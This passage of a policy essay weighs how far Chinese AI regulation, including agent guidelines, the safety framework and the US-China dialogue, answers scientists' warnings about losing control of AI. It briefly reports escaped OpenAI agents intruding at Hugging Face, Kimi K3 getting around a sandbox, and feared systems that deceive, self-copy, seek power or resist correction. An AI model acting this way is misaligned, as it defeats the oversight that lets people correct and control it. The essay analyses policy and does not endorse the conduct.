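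Xi may have taken some of his vocabulary from technical experts. In 2024 TC260's framework sorted AI risks into those inherent in the technology and those that arise from its use. According to Wen, the second edition added "derivative" risks, such as effects on jobs and ethics. Ten months later Xi told his Shanghai audience to pay close attention to "intrinsic and derivative risks". The third edition lists escape from human control as a possible derivative risk, so Xi's phrase covers the scientists' fear without singling it out. The terms are general enough that Xi's speechwriters could have found them elsewhere. But if they came from the framework, the experts who work with the CAC have influenced Xi's language on AI risk at least as visibly as the famous signatories have.

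In September 2025, the Geopolitechs writer judged that much of the academic debate on AI governance seemed to have little influence on policy, while the CAC kept its influence through TC260 and the framework. This is one observer's impression. It is hard to reconcile with the scholars' success in loosening the 2023 generative AI rules, but it fits the history of the framework, whose known authors are all institutions.

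Some of the resemblance between the scientists' statements and official texts may also come from the scientists borrowing the officials' language. The Chinese title of the IDAIS statement from Shanghai refers to the "human control" of advanced AI, almost two years after Xi made that phrase part of the official line. Scientists who want officials in Beijing to listen have good reason to express their fears in Xi's words.

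## Where official policy departs from what the scientists ask

Chinese officials can easily use the scientists' vocabulary, but the scientists also want audits, shutdowns, research money and bans, most of which would burden Chinese companies or the state budget. The Party-state acts on the warnings to the extent that it has made these measures policy.

### The demands compared with Chinese rules

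The table sets the main demands beside the closest known Chinese rule or policy in late 2026.

| What the scientists want | Closest Chinese rule or policy | Does China require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of models above a certain level of capability | Registration and testing of models that companies offer to the public | Something similar, mainly for content control |
| Independent audits | Standards that let developers commission outside assessments | No, audits are optional |
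| Testing before release, and delay of dangerous models | Regulators' practice of refusing a registration until a model's *anquan* satisfies them | Something similar, mainly for content control |
| Immediate shutdown of a system and all its copies if it crosses a red line | Guidelines on blocking improper behaviour by AI agents; "one-click control" in a voluntary framework | In part |
| About a third of AI research budgets for safety | None known | No |
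| Red lines against systems that deceive, copy themselves or seek power | Descriptions of the same dangers in a voluntary framework | No |
| No superintelligence until it is safe and the public supports it | None known; policy favours faster development | No |

Sheehan describes China's AI regulations as the most extensive and detailed in the world, with mandatory registration and testing of models at their centre. But China requires registration when a model is used in a service for the public, whereas the signatories in Oxford wanted it to depend on the model's abilities. A model far more capable than those offered to the public can therefore fall outside the rules if its developer keeps it in-house.

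The tests also began as a way to control information, and a model that gives the approved answer about Taiwan can still help somebody design a pathogen. Sheehan notes that regulators have more recently used the same tools to label AI-generated content, restrict companion chatbots and begin to make agents safer. They could next add a test for dangerous capabilities. This is the best argument in the table for the hopeful reading, though it concerns only what China could do.

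Independent audits remain optional for companies, so a careless developer can decline them. According to the Reuters report published by NDTV, Chinese standards allow developers to commission safety assessments from third parties, and envisage outside bodies and security researchers testing open models. The American developer Anthropic has proposed monitors who work inside AI companies, but China has not.

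The companies' voluntary promise to fund safety teams is the closest match to the scientists' demand on research budgets. Official policy is closer to the scientists' position on red lines, since the third edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework describes several of the behaviours that IDAIS wants to prohibit. But the framework doesn't forbid building systems capable of them.

### The agent rules and the missing AI law

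The rules for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, come closest to what the scientists want. In guidelines issued in May 2026, the CAC and other agencies told developers to get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. They also said users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions.

The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside poisoned data, manipulated algorithms and software vulnerabilities. So the drafters may have been thinking mostly of agents that malfunction or are taken over by an attacker and, for example, delete files or spend money without permission. But the scientists fear systems that resist correction. A developer who can reliably detect and block an agent's misbehaviour still has some protection against both kinds of failure.

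It is hard to tell from outside how binding the guidelines are. Reuters calls them guidelines but writes that they "require" things of developers. China has also started to draft a mandatory safety standard for agents, whose status should be clearer because companies have to comply with mandatory national standards but may ignore recommended ones. If the standard made developers prove that they could stop an agent and all its copies, China would have turned a large part of the Oxford demand for shutdowns into law. A standard about data protection and fraud would be useful but would leave that demand unmet.

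Chinese officials tend to regulate harm they can already see, which may explain why they addressed agents first. Thorbecke writes that the Chinese industry has been putting far more resources into agents and that even people without technical training were eager to try the agent OpenClaw. A recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, describes agents' behaviour as "untrustworthy".

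A comprehensive AI law could go further than the agent rules by covering models that developers never offer to the public. MIRI records that Xi, speaking in Shanghai in July 2026, asked for laws and regulations as well as monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The following month Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official responsible for AI, told a UN meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation. Research normally comes before a bill, and China had already delayed earlier plans for such a law. At the end of 2026, binding duties for frontier developers still seemed some way off.

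### The slowdown calls of September 2026

Events in September 2026 came close to a natural test of Beijing's attitude. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the leading laboratories to slow the development of their most powerful models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. Eleven months earlier, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin had signed a call for a ban on superintelligence, a more drastic step. If the Party-state shared Yao and Zhang's fear, one might expect it to welcome the American proposal.

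The official reaction to Amodei's essay was hostile. On 14 September the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). The Global Times had already called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. The state-run China Daily dismissed his suggestion as a "self-serving bid for profit", as quoted in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

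Of these three sources, only the Foreign Ministry spoke for China, and its wording was the mildest. Guo was answering a journalist's question about the essay. In the remarks that foreign outlets quote, he didn't claim that the danger was imaginary, and a day later he called for safeguards to keep AI from getting out of control. China Daily is an English-language paper for foreign readers, and the Global Times carries little official weight. Swaine found the same contrast in tone in Chinese reactions to the American "pivot" to Asia.

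Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, also published an article that weekend in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine under the CAC. He carries more authority than either newspaper. According to The Insider's Russian summary of a Washington Post report, he complained that certain countries invoke national security to cut others off from advanced technology. Chen also warned that AI in the hands of hostile forces could threaten China's political and ideological security and its critical infrastructure. He gave two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as examples.

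Chen's article appeared a day after Amodei's essay, so he probably wrote most or all of it beforehand. That makes it better evidence of what already worried the security ministry than of how the ministry reacted to the call for a slowdown. In the passages that foreign reports quote, Chen warns about powerful American systems and the people who control them, while Yao warns about systems that nobody controls, including Chinese ones.

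Amodei's proposal was a poor test of whether Beijing fears runaway AI, however, because he combined it with measures against China. He wanted tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. Exame's *Por que pesquisadores chineses não querem diminuir o ritmo do desenvolvimento* (2026) quotes his prediction that these measures would slow China enough to widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years. The Chinese government would have objected to that plan whether or not it feared losing control of AI.

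Beijing would have revealed more about its position by offering to discuss slower development if Washington lifted the chip controls. None of the reactions quoted abroad includes such an offer, which is slight evidence that the leadership did not want to slow down anyway.

Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, thinks China takes AI risk seriously but rejects the premise that its own progress is the problem. The Global Times commentary partly supports her. TRT Haber's *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor* quotes a passage in which the commentary's writers use the scientists' fear to argue for including China, saying that excluding it from global AI innovation would noticeably raise the risk of loss of control.

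Three days later, the same newspaper published a more dismissive view. Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* quotes Li Yong, a trade expert at the China Association of International Trade, who called the talk of runaway AI a "packaged narrative" that American investors use to protect their interests. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, predicted that no company would slow down because each wanted only its rivals to do so.

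It is unclear whether Yao, Xue, Zhang Ya-Qin or Zeng took a public position on Amodei's proposal. Agreeing with him would have been awkward, because a Chinese scientist who praised the essay would have seemed to also support American chip controls. If all four kept quiet, that would suggest that the state's tolerance has limits once the Foreign Ministry has taken a position, or at least that the scientists think so. Their silence wouldn't mean they had changed their minds about the danger.

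### Experts who defend the official position

Other Chinese experts rejected a slowdown without prompting from the Foreign Ministry. The day before Amodei's essay appeared, Zhang Xuanming, a researcher on Alibaba's Qwen models, argued on X that a pause is bearable for people who already have resources but not for people still building their careers. He thought a general pause could close the frontier to companies trying to catch up before they could compete. Lin Junyang, formerly the lead researcher on Qwen, and Ronny He, an engineer at the Shanghai company MiniMax, similarly complained that Americans were changing the rules.

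These engineers have an obvious commercial interest, but so do the American executives on the other side. They work much closer to frontier models than most professors do, so one can't dismiss them as ignorant of the technology. Their objection is mainly about fairness, and it would still apply if the danger were real.

Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the kind of risk that American companies were discussing. He suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" to encounter it too, though he acknowledged the need for balance. Thorbecke, who quotes him, thinks accelerating is the wrong answer for both countries. If Chinese officials think as Xu does, they may find the scientists' warnings believable and still regard the risk as a problem for later.

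Even the signatories sometimes defend official positions, as Xue did on Capitol Hill. In Paris in February 2025, Fu Ying defended open models against Yoshua Bengio.

Both sides of that dispute have reasonable arguments. Security teams can inspect an open model, modify it and use it for defence. Hugging Face, for example, used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to investigate the July intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents, after more tightly restricted American models were less useful. But criminals can modify an open model too. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, recently found a way around a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing. Copies of an open model stay in circulation even after such a discovery.

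Open models also matter to Chinese industry and diplomacy. According to Trivium, about 70 per cent of the models on Hugging Face that were adapted from an existing model now start from a Chinese one. Of all the scientists' demands, the London call to delay dangerous open models may therefore conflict most directly with what China is already doing successfully.

Fu signed a warning of existential risk in March 2024. Less than a year later, she took the position that openness makes AI safer, which suited Chinese industry. She may sincerely hold both views, since many Western researchers share the second. But judging her only by the statements she has signed would overstate her distance from official policy.

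### "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security"

The old Party line that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security helps explain which demands China has taken up. Under this doctrine, a backward economy is itself a security failure, because it leaves the country poor and dependent on foreigners who may cut off its supplies. Slowing AI development would therefore reduce a possible future danger but worsen one that officials believe they already face.

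American policy has made this way of thinking more persuasive in China. openDemocracy connects Chinese attitudes to AI with the "Century of Humiliation", the period, beginning with the Opium Wars, when foreign powers repeatedly defeated and exploited China. The US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, spoke of getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, a word that recalled the opium trade.

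The public gives leaders little reason to reconsider. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) describes both Chinese policymakers and the public as highly optimistic about AI. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that after DeepSeek's success, China's leaders encouraged local governments to deploy AI faster across critical infrastructure. The leaders therefore probably did not think the models of the time might escape control, though they could still have worried about future ones.

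The doctrine leaves room for safety measures that don't slow companies down much. Sheehan thinks China's existing regulations fit this description, and the agent guidelines seem to as well. Reserving a fixed share of research budgets for safety would divert money from development, and a ban on superintelligence would stop some development altogether. This difference explains most of the table, where China has something like the less disruptive measures, often for its own reasons, but nothing like the more disruptive ones.

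### The dialogue with the United States

Beijing rejected a slowdown but agreed to discuss AI risks with Washington. Trump and Xi agreed on a government dialogue after their Beijing summit in May 2026. At the White House in September, they added a channel for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from the two governments, both promising an exchange of views on risks and benefits. The American text calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese text calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Trump dislikes the term "AI" and uses "super intelligence" for the technology in general, so the American name does not refer to the superintelligence that Yao and Zhang want to prohibit.

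On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the talks to lead to the two countries exchanging best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). Pre-release testing is one of the scientists' main demands. But this was an American official's expectation, and exchanging methods wouldn't oblige either country to use them.

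Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This resembles a red line, but it limits how armies use AI without restricting what laboratories build. The Chinese wording was broader. In Xinhua's summary, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi asks both countries to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, and the quoted line does not mention the military.

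Little else seems to have followed by the end of November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found promises of more cooperation on AI in the Chinese account of the meeting, but no major breakthrough. The two governments had yet to settle how the incident channel would work, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. It is unclear whether the dialogue took place in November, as the Chinese announcement had promised. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

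Xi sounded more willing than Trump to coordinate on AI safety in Shenzhen, where Trump told the other leaders that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI. But Xi's support for international rules also serves China's ambition to shape them. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) describes China as spending the year building a rival governance body and closing the gap with American developers.

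The incident channel is useful to Beijing whether or not officials fear runaway AI. Chen's article suggests that China's security ministry worries about American agents breaking into Chinese power grids, and a government with that worry would want an early warning and somebody to call. Agreeing to the channel is therefore weak evidence that officials share the scientists' fear of runaway AI.

It would be a better indication if Beijing used the channel to report an accident of its own, but there are reasons to doubt that it would. Thorbecke recalls that during the 2023 spy-balloon crisis, Beijing declined the Pentagon's call on a crisis line. Trivium suggests that a major security incident might persuade Beijing to restrict open models, but that, judging by its handling of COVID-19, the government would close itself off rather than share what had happened.

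Sheehan also suggests judging Chinese intentions by whether officials would do more on safety only in exchange for looser export controls on chips. He thinks Americans should walk away if looser controls are all the Chinese side wants, because half-hearted safety work done as a concession to another country won't succeed. Officials who feared losing control of AI for China's own sake would have reason to test Chinese models even if they got no chips in return.

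### Concern without action in other countries

Other governments' policies also depart from such warnings, so the gap in China doesn't prove that Beijing is unconcerned. In the United States, the heads of leading AI companies asked for slower development, and within two days Trump called such efforts a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake America. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) describes both presidents as having rejected a slowdown.

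Fear of China discourages caution even among Americans who are worried about AI. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes conversations in Washington with people who wanted the United States to increase its lead over China so that it could slow down more comfortably later. When she asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She concludes that unless Americans deal with this anxiety, "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against controlling the speed of development. Chinese officials who fear both runaway AI and American dominance could easily reason the same way.

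But the comparison doesn't show that the scientists' warnings are Beijing's own view. Although it gives a reason not to treat inaction as proof of indifference, evidence that Beijing is concerned still has to come from elsewhere. Amodei runs one of the most important AI companies in America, and it would have been a serious mistake to take his essay for the American government's view.

China's leaders also have fewer excuses for inaction than American ones. They imposed costly rules on large technology companies in 2021, and their regulators have since held back chatbots on *anquan* grounds. The Party accepts slower growth when it believes its own control is at stake. If its leaders were convinced that frontier AI might soon escape that control, the development doctrine probably wouldn't stop them from imposing tougher rules on AI developers. They haven't done so, which suggests they consider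 the danger distant or manageable, or fear falling behind the United States more.
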